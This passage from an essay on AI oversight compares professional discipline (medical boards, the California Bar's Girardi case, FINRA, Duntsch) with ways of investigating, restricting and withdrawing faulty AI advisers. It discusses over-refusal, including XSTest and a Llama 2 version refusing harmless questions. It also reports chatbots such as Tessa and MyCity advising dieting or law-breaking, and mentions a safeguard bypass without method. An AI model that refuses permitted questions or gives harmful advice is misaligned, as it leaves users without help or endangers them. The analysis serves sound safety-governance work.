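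How much the panel's membership matters is also uncertain. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) followed American boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that they disciplined doctors more often when they had more staff and were organisationally independent of the state government. A larger share of members from outside the profession made no detectable difference. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that doctors dominated nearly all these boards, so the data could not show what happens when outsiders have real power. Until somebody tests that, it would be unwise to expect one or two lay members to make up for a shortage of investigators.

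### Two hundred and five complaints about one lawyer

Thomas Girardi was a prominent Los Angeles trial lawyer. According to the State Bar of California's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022), the Bar opened 205 disciplinary matters about him over 40 years. About 120 involved the accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money. The Bar did not publicly discipline him until his disbarment in 2022, by which time he had harmed hundreds of clients.

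The first 17 matters on the Bar's list date from 1982 to 1987, and the Bar closed all of them for insufficient evidence. Each decision may have looked reasonable by itself. But if each complaint had only a 10% chance of being well founded, and the complaints were independent, the chance that at least one was well founded would be 83% (1 − 0.9¹⁷). A busy lawyer will attract more complaints than one with few clients, so the number alone doesn't prove misconduct, but it was a good reason to examine this lawyer's accounts.

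Other lawyers besides Girardi benefited. The California State Auditor's *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) describes a lawyer who drew 165 complaints in seven years but still had an active licence and had not been disciplined. The Bar closed 87 complaints about another lawyer over 20 years, then sought his disbarment after a federal court convicted him of money laundering. It had closed several complaints about a third lawyer because the clients withdrew them. When it later looked at his bank records, it found he had taken nearly $41,000 from clients.

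Staff also struggled to see patterns because the Bar's software had 672 types of allegation and did not group similar ones. The Bar now searches automatically for earlier complaints using 25 broad categories, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Bar also no longer closes a case merely because the complainant has withdrawn.

Girardi also had friends at the Bar. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023), by a law firm the Bar had hired, concluded that his connections had more likely than not affected how the Bar handled complaints. One Bar investigator, his wife and their business received over $600,000 from Girardi's firm, although there was no evidence that the investigator decided any Girardi case. A prosecutor who helped close several cases had attended Girardi's parties. Another investigator,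 whose daughter had worked at Girardi's firm, later closed two cases for insufficient evidence, and an auditor found that he had not properly investigated either one.

An earlier reviewer had read only the case files. The State Bar of California reports that she found many complaints the Bar had closed without a full investigation or despite facts that warranted discipline, but no document showing improper influence. The law firm found the connections by interviewing 74 witnesses and searching for evidence outside the files. An auditor who sees only the files a company has prepared could miss the same kind of problem.

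### The cost of delay

Miller (2013), of the Florida Center for Investigative Reporting, found that Florida's medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve misconduct charges between 2010 and 2012. The table applies this delay and others to the hypothetical health-advice model, whose faulty update causes 1,000 extra seriously harmful answers a month.

| Process | Average time | Extra harmful answers meanwhile |
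|---|---|---|
| California, complaints resolved in fiscal 2012 | 264 days | 8,700 |
| Texas, complaints resolved in one quarter of 2013 | 282 days | 9,300 |
| Florida, charges resolved in 2010–2012 | 434 days | 14,300 |
| New York, full field investigations in 2023 | 664 days | 21,800 |
| Florida, complaint to final order in 1994, with an administrative hearing | 40 months | 40,000 |

The New York figure comes from a Newsday investigation, and the last one from OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office. The times are not strictly comparable because they start and end at different points. New York's, for instance, leaves out everything after the investigation stage. The answers are also an upper estimate for a model that changes often, since a later update might remove the fault by chance.

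Some of the delay comes from a lack of money. New York's investigators had roughly the same budget as 20 years earlier, while the number of doctors had grown by 48%. Delay also helps the accused. A lawyer who defends New York doctors told Newsday that "delay is our best strategy", because witnesses move away and records get lost. Florida set up a special unit for urgent cases, but Miller reports that some of its emergency actions still took more than a year.

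If an AI adviser gives 1,000 extra harmful answers a month, each day of delay adds about 33. A provider that took two days to decide would expose about 66 more people, compared with 14,300 on a medical board's timetable. Providers don't need to take that long, but a backlog of unread reports could cause a similar delay.

### When a provider judges its own model

A provider that investigates its own model has some of the same problems as a board of doctors judging a colleague. Its staff know how the model works, but they may have built the update under investigation or announced it to customers, and they may own shares in the company. Their conflict of interest is in some ways worse, because a doctor on a board rarely loses money when the board suspends a colleague.

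People whose other roles could bias their decisions may honestly believe they are impartial. Newsday reports that the chairman of New York's disciplinary board is also the most senior employee of the state's main medical lobby. An ethics review found no conflict, and he takes no part in hearings. Even so, a patient whose complaint led to no action might doubt the system was fair. At an AI company, the person who decides whether a fault is serious should not report to the manager responsible for the product's growth.

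A provider could also hire an outside auditor, but coming from outside does not by itself make an auditor independent. The State Bar of California had an outside reviewer who checked closed cases twice a year. But the State Auditor found that the Bar kept using the same reviewer, that the reviewer did not choose the cases, and that the findings went to management instead of the governing board. An AI auditor should draw its own sample from the complete log, including cases the provider has closed. It should report to the company's board and a regulator at the same time, and its contract should have a fixed term that the provider cannot cut short because of an unwelcome finding.

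The auditor also has to write its own conclusions. When the State Bar of California's prosecutors had a conflict of interest, their rules required them to hand the case to an independent lawyer. The law firm Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg discovered that a senior Bar official had secretly written some of these lawyers' case analyses, including one about Girardi. The Bar later commissioned a separate investigation of the practice, which covered 2010 to 2015.

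### Sorting reports and preserving evidence

The framework in the General Medical Council's *New GMC guidance to ensure greater clarity and consistency* starts with the seriousness of a concern. An AI provider should do the same, judging an answer by the harm it could cause and not only by what happened to the person who reported it. Even if that person ignored the warfarin advice, the next user may follow it.

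The provider should write down its deadlines and thresholds before release, when nobody yet knows which product or customer they will affect. The numbers below are a starting point for a health adviser, not an established standard.

| Severity | Example | An expert reads it within | When to restrict the model temporarily | Decision due within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A user is bleeding after following the warfarin advice | 1 hour | A clinician confirms the danger and the model repeats the error at least once | 24 hours |
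| Serious | The same advice, with no known injury | 1 day | Two clinicians confirm the danger and the error recurs in at least 5% of reruns | 3 days |
| Minor | A wrong opening time for a clinic | 2 weeks | No restriction; correct it in the next update | 30 days |

If staff award points for "unsafe advice", "missing warning" and "drug interaction", they will count one mistake in the ibuprofen answer three times, which is the error the Court of Appeal described. They should count separate faults instead.

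As soon as a case opens, the provider should stop automatically deleting anything connected with it, including the conversation, the model's weights and standing instructions, the pages its search tool retrieved and the settings that control how random its answers are. The provider should also keep pre-release test results, earlier complaints on the same subject and staff messages about the update. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg collected over 950,000 documents, but many of the Bar's old emails no longer existed, and some witnesses had forgotten the events or died. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose as much evidence in that time.

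### Reproducing the fault

Investigators can next run the reported conversation 100 times on the current version and 100 times on the previous one. If the current version approves ibuprofen 78 times and the previous version once, the update is almost certainly responsible. To narrow down the cause, staff can put back one old component at a time. If restoring the old standing instructions removes the error, the provider may not need to retrain the model. Staff should also vary the wording and the patient's details, because a correction that works only for the reported conversation will protect few patients.

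If a model makes an error in 5% of runs, ten attempts to reproduce it will all miss it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and investigators need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce an error in a handful of attempts is therefore a poor reason to close a case. The original transcript already proves that the model gave the answer, so only the frequency of the error is uncertain.

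Before closing a case, investigators should search for earlier reports on the same subject, including closed ones, and ask whether other deployers have seen the problem. The panel that heard Lapaglia's case would have learned a lot from such a search.

### Who may overrule whom

A written threshold is of little use if an executive can ignore it. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though its testers had doubts. For an AI adviser, any trained member of the safety team on duty should be able to impose a temporary restriction. Two people, one from outside the company, should have to agree to lift it early, much as the two British case examiners have to agree. Anyone who overrules the threshold should give written reasons to the auditor and the regulator.

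Investigators need job security too. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg found that the State Bar's executive director dismissed two senior prosecutors while they were pressing for serious charges against Girardi. The executive director's office was not supposed to interfere in the prosecutors' work.

Somebody must also be able to challenge a decision that is too lenient. American courts cannot make a board's sanction harsher, but in Britain the GMC and the Professional Standards Authority can appeal if they think a tribunal has failed to protect the public. Kingsley Napley notes that courts review these appeals more narrowly than appeals by doctors. A user or deployer who reports a harmful answer should have a similar right to appeal when the provider closes the case. But the State Auditor found that few complainants appealed against the Bar's decisions, so the outside auditor should also re-examine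 a random sample of closed cases.

### The cost of acting too readily

Investigations can make professionals avoid risk in ways that hurt patients. Wilkinson and Marshall (2021), in *Health practitioner experience of Health and Disability Commissioner investigations*, interviewed 13 New Zealand doctors, nurses and midwives whom the Commissioner had investigated after complaints. Some kept better notes afterwards, which was probably an improvement. But one family doctor described passing patients on to hospital specialists instead of using their own judgement, and a nurse's service stopped accepting young people. Three of the 13 gave up their professional registration during or after the investigation.

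The participants had answered advertisements, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. Earlier surveys of New Zealand doctors also found more defensive medicine and less trust in patients after complaints. Both the interviews and the surveys rely on professionals' own accounts, and neither shows how many patients were worse off. The length of the process may have caused some of the harm, since the full investigations in the interview study took two to eight years.

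A provider that fears complaints may train its model to refuse every question that resembles the one that caused trouble, or to answer only "see a doctor". Researchers call this over-refusal. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. That model is now very old, but any provider that trains only on examples of harmful answers can create the same problem.

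Over-refusal spreads faster than defensive medicine because one change affects every user at once. It is also harder to notice than harmful advice. Someone who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may complain, but someone who has a stroke after stopping warfarin because the model wouldn't discuss it probably won't connect the stroke to the refusal. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of the difficult cases that Wu and colleagues used. The share is probably much lower for everyday questions, but it is not zero. Every correction should therefore have to pass both a set of questions that the model should decline or answer with a warning and a set that it should simply answer.

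How much good a restriction does depends on whether the fault is real. Suppose the provider blocks all 10,000 monthly questions about blood thinners. If the update is faulty, the block prevents about 1,010 seriously harmful answers a month and does more good than harm unless more than about one in ten of the people turned away end up in comparable danger. If the alarm was false, the block prevents only about 10 such answers a month, and it does more harm than good if more than one in 1,000 of those people end up in comparable danger.

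The provider can find out which of these situations it is in by reproducing the fault. If the check takes three hours, the adviser will give about four more harmful answers in that time, which is usually acceptable to avoid cutting off 10,000 people by mistake. But if it takes three weeks, the adviser will give about 700.

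## Restricting, suspending and withdrawing a model

Once investigators confirm a fault, someone must choose how to protect users. Licensing boards have long made such choices, but there is little good evidence about what their sanctions achieve.

### Doctors and lawyers who offend again

Allensworth and Gallagher report that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction were over 20 times as likely as doctors with a clean record to face new discipline. Lawyers with an earlier sanction were 30 times as likely as lawyers without one.

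The doctors' ratio comes from a 2007 study by Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred. According to *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022), 9.7% of doctors in that study reoffended after a mild sanction and more than 20% after a medium or severe one. The rate for doctors with a clean record was therefore about 1%. The lawyers' ratio comes from Rozema's *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market* (2024). His figures for Florida are similar. ABA Journal's *Expunging attorney discipline records could come with risks, according to new paper* reports that 38% of disciplined lawyers there who kept their licences reoffended within five years. Among lawyers with a clean record, 0.2% faced discipline each year, or about 1% over five years.

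Both ratios compare known offenders with people who had no record, so neither shows that sanctions fail. Suppose a board sanctions 1,000 doctors and 200 of them offend again, while 10 in every 1,000 doctors with a clean record offend. The ratio is 20 whether 400 of the sanctioned doctors would have reoffended without the sanction, in which case it halved the number, or only 150 would have, in which case it made things worse. To measure the effect, researchers would need a group of similar offenders who went unpunished, and no responsible board would create one. Boards also tend to reserve severe sanctions for the worst cases, so the higher rate after those sanctions doesn't show that severity increases reoffending.

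Disciplined doctors can also be sanctioned for breaking an earlier order, which a doctor with a clean record can't do. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) covers 975 clinicians whom Washington State's medical commission disciplined between 2008 and 2020. The commission disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again, and 48% of the repeat sanctions were for failing to comply with an earlier order.

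Some of the difference in risk between past offenders and other professionals lasts a long time. Florida's bar removes disciplinary records from its website after ten years. In *Hiding Lawyer Misconduct*, Rozema (2025) found that lawyers whose records had been removed were still 10 times as likely to offend as lawyers with a clean record, but that removing the records had no effect on reoffending. By contrast, *Deleting Misconduct* found evidence that deleting allegations from American stockbrokers' public records made the brokers more likely to reoffend. Brokers request deletion from an arbitrator assigned by chance, so the study could separate the effect of deletion from differences between brokers. A visible record may therefore restrain some professionals.

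AI providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking a model the same questions with and without a restriction. But a provider may have replaced the faulty version by the time the next fault appears, so a regulator should count repeat faults against the provider, whose training and testing methods carry over to new versions. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revocation when a doctor keeps committing lesser offences, especially after remedial efforts. Similarly, a provider with three dangerous drug-interaction faults in a year might lose permission to offer advice on medicines, even if it corrected each one within a day.

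### Restrictions that cover only the last offence

Boards often forbid only what a professional did last time. When Tennessee took away Lapaglia's right to prescribe controlled drugs, he used his partner's name instead. Allensworth and Gallagher describe another Tennessee doctor, an obstetrician who had apparently traded drugs for sex with eleven patients. The board revoked his licence in 2017 and restored it in 2018 on condition that all his patients had a chaperone. A chaperone can watch an examination but not a meeting after work, and may not know whether a prescription is justified.

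The Texas medical board barred a neurologist from seeing female patients for ten years after women accused him of sexual misconduct. Soon after he was allowed to treat women again, a male patient made a similar accusation. The ban would not have protected that patient even if it had still been in force. The neurologist lost his licence in 2018.

PBI Education, which runs remedial courses, followed 210 Californian clinicians for six to 11 years after they passed one. It reports in *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* that six (2.9%) repeated their original offence and 14 (6.7%) committed a different one. The company has an interest in low reoffending rates, and it left out people who failed the course. In Washington, none of the repeat offenders first disciplined for sexual misconduct was disciplined for it again. Of the four who worked alone, two later broke the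 terms of their orders and two provided substandard care. A board that counted only repeats of the original offence would record all four as successes.

These numbers suggest that a narrow restriction is safe only if the cause of the problem is equally narrow. They don't prove that blocking one kind of misconduct causes another. There are many more ways to commit a different offence than to repeat the same one, so different offences might be more common anyway.

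A narrow restriction on a model can also miss a wider fault. A provider could stop the health-advice model from discussing ibuprofen with people on warfarin. But if the faulty update made the model overlook medication lists in general, it would still approve naproxen, a similar painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding. Staff should test other dangerous combinations before relying on a narrow block. Asking about each of 40 drug pairs 29 times takes 1,160 answers. For any pair the model gets wrong 10% of the time, this gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If several pairs fail, the block should cover drug interactions in general.

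Restrictions can also change whom a professional serves. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Rebecca Haw Allensworth, explains that hospitals and insurers often turn away disciplined doctors, while employers that struggle to recruit accept them. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons had a record of serious discipline, eight times the rate among the state's doctors generally. Rozema found that disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar colleagues to end up in firms with little oversight and in fields with unsophisticated clients.

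A model with a bad record could follow the same path. A hospital with its own safety staff might drop it, while a cheap app with no clinicians kept it. The provider should therefore make safety restrictions mandatory for every deployer.

### Seven measures, from a warning to permanent withdrawal

The times below assume that the provider has prepared each measure before it is needed.

| Measure | Who can impose it | How fast | How harm can continue | What evidence should lift it |
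|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning beside answers | Provider or deployer | Under an hour | Users ignore the warning | The corrected model passes tests for the fault |
| Blocked topic | Provider or deployer | Hours | Users describe the topic in words the filter doesn't recognise | About 3,000 varied test answers on the topic without a serious error |
| Mandatory human review | Deployer, or a provider with its own experts | A day, if reviewers are on call | Tired reviewers approve bad answers | Reviewers who also catch planted faults find no more errors than before the fault |
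| Restriction to some users | Provider or deployer | Minutes, if it can already tell users apart | People share accounts or lie about who they are | A supervised trial with the excluded users |
| Rollback | Provider; a deployer, if it can choose the version | An hour to a day | Some deployers stay on the faulty version | The new version does at least as well as the old one on the same cases, then in a small share of real use |
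| Suspension | Provider; deployer for its own service; a court or regulator with the legal power | Minutes | Users go to another deployer of the same model | The provider has found the cause, and an outside auditor has tested the correction |
| Permanent withdrawal | Provider; a court or regulator with the legal power | Minutes to switch off, weeks to help users move | The model returns under another name | None; a successor needs a fresh assessment |

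The table orders these measures by their burden on the provider, and users may rank them differently. A rollback can restore safer answers without taking anything important away from users, whereas mandatory review could leave a worried patient waiting all weekend. Because a model has no career to protect, the provider doesn't need to try the measures in order and can start with whichever leaves users safest.

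The milder measures would still let some harmful answers through. A filter that recognises 90% of conversations about blood thinners would miss about 100 of the faulty update's 1,000 extra harmful answers a month. Human review would miss about 50 if reviewers caught 95% of false statements, as they did in the earlier example with planted faults. Reviewing all 10,000 monthly answers about blood thinners at five minutes each would also take 833 hours, roughly the work of six full-time clinicians.

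The figure of 3,000 clean answers needed to lift a block comes from the earlier sample-size calculation. That many clean answers would rule out a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 answers.

### Tessa and MyCity

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. In a randomised trial with 700 women, a version that could give only prewritten replies reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for somebody with anorexia. The charity initially disputed her account, but took Tessa offline within days, after seeing screenshots.

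New York City's MyCity chatbot lasted much longer. Mayor Eric Adams launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In March 2024, reporters showed that it was telling people to break the law. Futurism's *Fight City Hall* describes an answer that correctly explained how employers must report tips, then concluded that they could keep some of the money. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* adds that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

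The city left the chatbot running, Offenhartz (2024) reported days later in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Adams admitted that it had problems but said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city told users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice, although it had built the chatbot to give advice on city rules.

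In January 2026, about 22 months after the first reports, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable", according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*, but made the announcement while discussing the city's $12 billion budget gap. The chatbot had cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued.

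One likely reason for the difference is who was harmed. Tessa's advice endangered the people the charity existed to help, and a user could publish what she had seen. MyCity's bad advice went to employers and landlords, who might have profited from it. The workers and tenants it could harm would probably never learn that a chatbot was involved. The mayor had also praised the project publicly, so withdrawing it would have been embarrassing.

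Both decisions depended on the judgement of an organisation that had chosen the chatbot. If the city had had a written threshold, such as suspending the chatbot when an error recurs in 5% of reruns, it could have tested the tips question 100 times and decided the same day.

### Who can order a stop

An authority may need to step in when a provider or deployer refuses to act, but few laws specify how. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

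The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must suspend such a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The EU has postponed both duties until at least December 2027. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would use that power over bad advice about ibuprofen. South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown, but only when a government agency asks for one.

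According to Perez, no AI-specific US law gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation. Authorities therefore rely on other laws, as Pennsylvania did when it used its rules on unlicensed medical practice against Character.AI.

The federal government did something similar in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released a powerful model called Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it or a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass, and restored access in stages that ended on 1 July.

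The case was about national security, not bad advice, but it has lessons for AI advisers. A provider that wants to restrict a model to some users must withdraw it from everyone if it can't tell which users are allowed. If a fault affects only children, for example, the provider needs a reliable way to identify adults before it can keep serving them. The staged return is also worth copying, because it let Anthropic test the correction before every user depended on it.

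Perez also studied 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that in about 80% nobody stopped the system. When AI caused harm through information, somebody could often have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. The 80% is not a good estimate for AI advisers, because two AI models classified the cases and the database includes deepfakes and frauds, which may not involve a service that anyone could switch off.

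The city could have switched off its MyCity chatbot at any time, which shows that having the authority to stop a model isn't enough. An outside regulator should be able to order a temporary stop when a provider or deployer misses its own written deadline. The order should state which tests the model must pass to return, and it could expire after 14 days unless the regulator presented its evidence to a court or tribunal.

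### When withdrawal does more harm

Removing a bad adviser protects people only if they find something better. The charity was closing its telephone helpline when it took Tessa offline, so some people lost both sources of help.

Suppose the provider of the health-advice model has confirmed that the faulty update doubled seriously harmful answers from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. A manager proposes suspending the whole model. The provider first needs to estimate where users would take their 1,000,000 monthly questions instead. The following figures are invented.

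| What users would do instead | Questions | Serious harm per 1,000 questions | Cases of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask another chatbot | 500,000 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Search the web, ask a friend or guess | 300,000 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Ask a pharmacist or doctor | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100,000 | 5 | 500 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 3.22 | 3,220 |

A case here means a seriously harmful answer or an equally dangerous failure to get help. On these figures, suspension would lead to 3,220 cases a month, more than if the faulty version were left running, but the provider has other options.

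| Decision | Cases among people who use the model | Cases among people who can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty update running | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Suspend the model | 0 | 3,220 | 3,220 |
| Block questions about blood thinners | 990 | 32 | 1,022 |
| Roll back to the earlier version | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Blocking advice on blood thinners is almost as good as a rollback if the filter works. People who take these drugs may be in more danger than most if they go without advice. Even if their risk were ten times as high as the table assumes, the block would lead to about 1,310 cases, far fewer than 2,000.

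The provider should choose the measure that leaves the least serious harm in total, counting people who lose access as well as those who keep it. For a choice between full suspension and doing nothing, it should suspend the model if:

*h* > *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + …

Here *h* is the model's rate of serious harm, each *s* is the share of users who would turn to one alternative, and the matching numbered *h* is that alternative's rate of serious harm. In the example, the model's rate is 0.2% and the alternatives' average is 0.322%, so suspension fails the test. If the other chatbots were as safe as the health-advice model was before the update, the average would fall to 0.222%. If web searches were also half as dangerous as assumed, the average would be 0.162% and suspension would pass.

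The weakness of this rule is that any provider can claim its users would switch to something worse. Two providers with equally faulty models could even each use the other as an excuse. Regulators should therefore accept the argument only with evidence gathered before the dispute. After an ordinary outage, a provider could ask a random sample of users what they did instead, and outside experts could test the most common alternatives on the same cases. Without such evidence, the regulator could assume that the alternatives are as safe as the model's last sound version. In the example, suspension would then lead to 1,000 cases, which is clearly better than leaving the fault in place.

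A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Someone with a pharmacy next door loses little when the model goes offline, but someone who uses it every evening to work out an insulin dose may be in danger by the next morning. The provider should contact people who rely on it for such tasks and give them a number to call and a copy of their records. If the insulin advice is sound, it could stay available while the rest of the service is down. But a lack of alternatives should not be a reason to leave some users with a dangerous adviser, as has happened to patients in prisons.

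These measures also do not help people who have already followed the bad advice. If the statistical alarm sounds after nine days, about 300 people will have received an extra harmful answer. The provider can search its logs for these people and send them a warning written by a clinician.

### Keeping an earlier version ready

A rollback is the best option in the example, but only if the provider can do it quickly. The faulty update causes about 1.4 extra harmful answers an hour, so users will receive one or two more during a rollback that takes an hour. If the provider needs two weeks to find the old version, rebuild its search tools and test it, users will receive about 470 more.

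The provider should therefore store the earlier version's weights together with the standing instructions, search tools and safety filters used with them. It also needs enough computing capacity to serve every user from the earlier version, and staff should practise the switch. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o, even though the earlier version was recent.

An old version kept in reserve may lack a correction made since its release, such as a new warning about a drug, or have safeguards that people have since learned to bypass. Each time the provider adds a test case for the current model, it should run the case on the reserve version too. If the reserve fails, staff can add the missing warning to its instructions or choose another version. Tessa's scripted version might have served as a reserve, since researchers had already tested it, but somebody would still have had to check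 that it worked without the generative features.

Keeping a tested earlier version in reserve also lets the provider act on weaker evidence. If the alarm is false, a rollback means users lose the update's improvements for a few days, whereas a suspension means they all have to go elsewhere. The provider can therefore roll back as soon as a clinician confirms that an answer is dangerous and the error recurs, and look for the cause afterwards.

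## Stopping a withdrawn model from returning

Withdrawing a model protects people only if its fault doesn't reach them again through another product. Professionals often return to work after losing a job or a licence, and the best figures on how often they do come from American finance.

### Financial advisers who find another firm

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million people registered with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator, between 2005 and 2015. Their data came from BrokerCheck, a free public website that shows each person's employers, customer disputes and disciplinary history. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. This included complaints that ended in a settlement as well as sanctions and convictions, so some of these advisers may have done nothing wrong.

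| In the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found another job in the industry | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Individual firms were fairly strict, but other firms undid much of the effect by hiring the advisers who left. Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, advisers with misconduct records went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed more people with such records. Firms with high rates of misconduct were also less likely to part with an adviser after a new offence.

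All these records were public, so publication alone did not keep offenders out. Many clients may not know that BrokerCheck exists. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't prove advisers target people who are unlikely to check. Still, a register of AI models that relied on users to check it would probably leave the same people unprotected.

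### Leaving one regulator for another

In these data, a broker who gave up his FINRA registration to sell insurance would have appeared to leave the industry. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) therefore combined brokers' records with those of investment advisers and insurance sellers. About 457,000 people left FINRA's register between 2012 and 2022, and 27% of them stayed in the industry under another regulator. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had records only of insurance licences still valid in 2022.

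Of the brokers who appeared under another regulator within a year of leaving, 79% had an insurance licence. The paper's abstract omits this condition, so the figure looks like a share of all brokers who left.

Almost 14% of the former brokers who stayed in insurance had a record of misconduct, about twice the rate among brokers generally. Fewer than 15% were licensed to sell home or car insurance, safer work where past misconduct might not matter, while 92% could sell annuities, which are often complicated retirement investments. Somebody with a licence may not use it, but the researchers checked 100 online profiles at random and found at least 60 people selling insurance.

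In 2008, FINRA barred a Florida broker from working for any of its member firms after alleging that he had sent clients false statements to hide their losses. The federal commodities regulator effectively barred him too. He had worked in insurance since 1978, and in 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence. He did not have to apply for anything new, so nobody had an occasion to check his past.

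Stricter rules in one part of the industry can push people into another. In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed making it expensive for firms to hire or keep brokers with a serious record. High-risk brokers who also had insurance licences then left brokerage at a higher rate. Honigsberg and colleagues report that 98% of the high-risk brokers who left brokerage were in insurance at the end of the study, and that none had left financial services. The second claim is hard to believe, because a few people in any such group will retire or die. The sample may have excluded anyone with no current registration.

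The researchers had to track these people by matching names and postcodes, because brokers and investment advisers share one system of identification numbers but insurance sellers have another. Most states refused their requests for information about misconduct by insurance sellers, often because the information was confidential or nobody kept track of it.

### Erased records

Brokers can also ask an arbitrator to delete a customer's or firm's allegation from BrokerCheck. *Deleting Misconduct* counted 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12% of such allegations. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), deletion was meant to be an "extraordinary remedy", and the arbitrator must find either that the allegation is factually impossible, clearly wrong or false, or that the broker was not involved.

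Brokers who had an allegation deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct allegations. The gap should have been much smaller if all the deleted allegations had been false, which suggests that the high success rate doesn't only reflect brokers bringing strong cases. Some kinds of business may attract more false complaints than others, though, and this could explain part of the gap.

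The study's evidence that deletion itself increases reoffending calls for some caution. Much of the increase consisted of later allegations that the brokers also managed to delete, so some brokers may have learned how to clear their records instead of behaving worse. The researchers conclude that regulators should check more allegations before publishing them, rather than relying on deletion afterwards.

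### Christopher Duntsch in Dallas

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area in about two years. According to ProPublica, 33 of them were injured during or after surgery. At Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, he left one patient paralysed in February 2012, and another bled to death soon afterwards. The hospital reviewed his cases and decided that he had to leave. But it let him resign in April with a letter negotiated by lawyers that said all concerns about him had been closed. Because he had officially left by choice and had been off work for less than 31 days, the hospital did not have to tell the National Practitioner Data Bank.

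Dallas Medical Center let Duntsch operate in July, before it had finished checking his references. Robert Henderson, a surgeon there, told the Texas Observer (*Anatomy of a Tragedy*, 2013) that Baylor had emailed that there were no problems. Baylor said it gives comprehensive information when another hospital makes a proper request. Within days, one of Duntsch's patients was dying and another could barely move her legs. Duntsch left that week. ProPublica reports that the hospital let him resign and did not notify the Data Bank, but Henderson said its chief executive fired Duntsch and reported him to the state medical board.

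Meanwhile, a hospital in McKinney had refused to let him operate because of his record at Baylor, but its report to the Data Bank is dated January 2013, six months later. Another hospital, University General, held a dinner in May to introduce him as its new neurosurgeon, but a patient's lawyer told the Texas Observer that he was already operating there in January. University General may therefore have hired him before the McKinney report arrived, in which case a search of the Data Bank then would have found nothing.

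The medical board suspended Duntsch in June 2013, after investigating him for about ten months. Investigations were confidential, so his public record stayed clean during that time. The board revoked his licence in December, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2017.

Finance and medicine have the same weaknesses. A hospital or regulator can usually remove someone only from work it controls, and letting the person leave quietly is easier than documenting the reasons for removal. The next employer then finds an incomplete record or doesn't check. It may also have a financial reason not to check carefully, since the average neurosurgeon brings a hospital $2.4 million a year in revenue.

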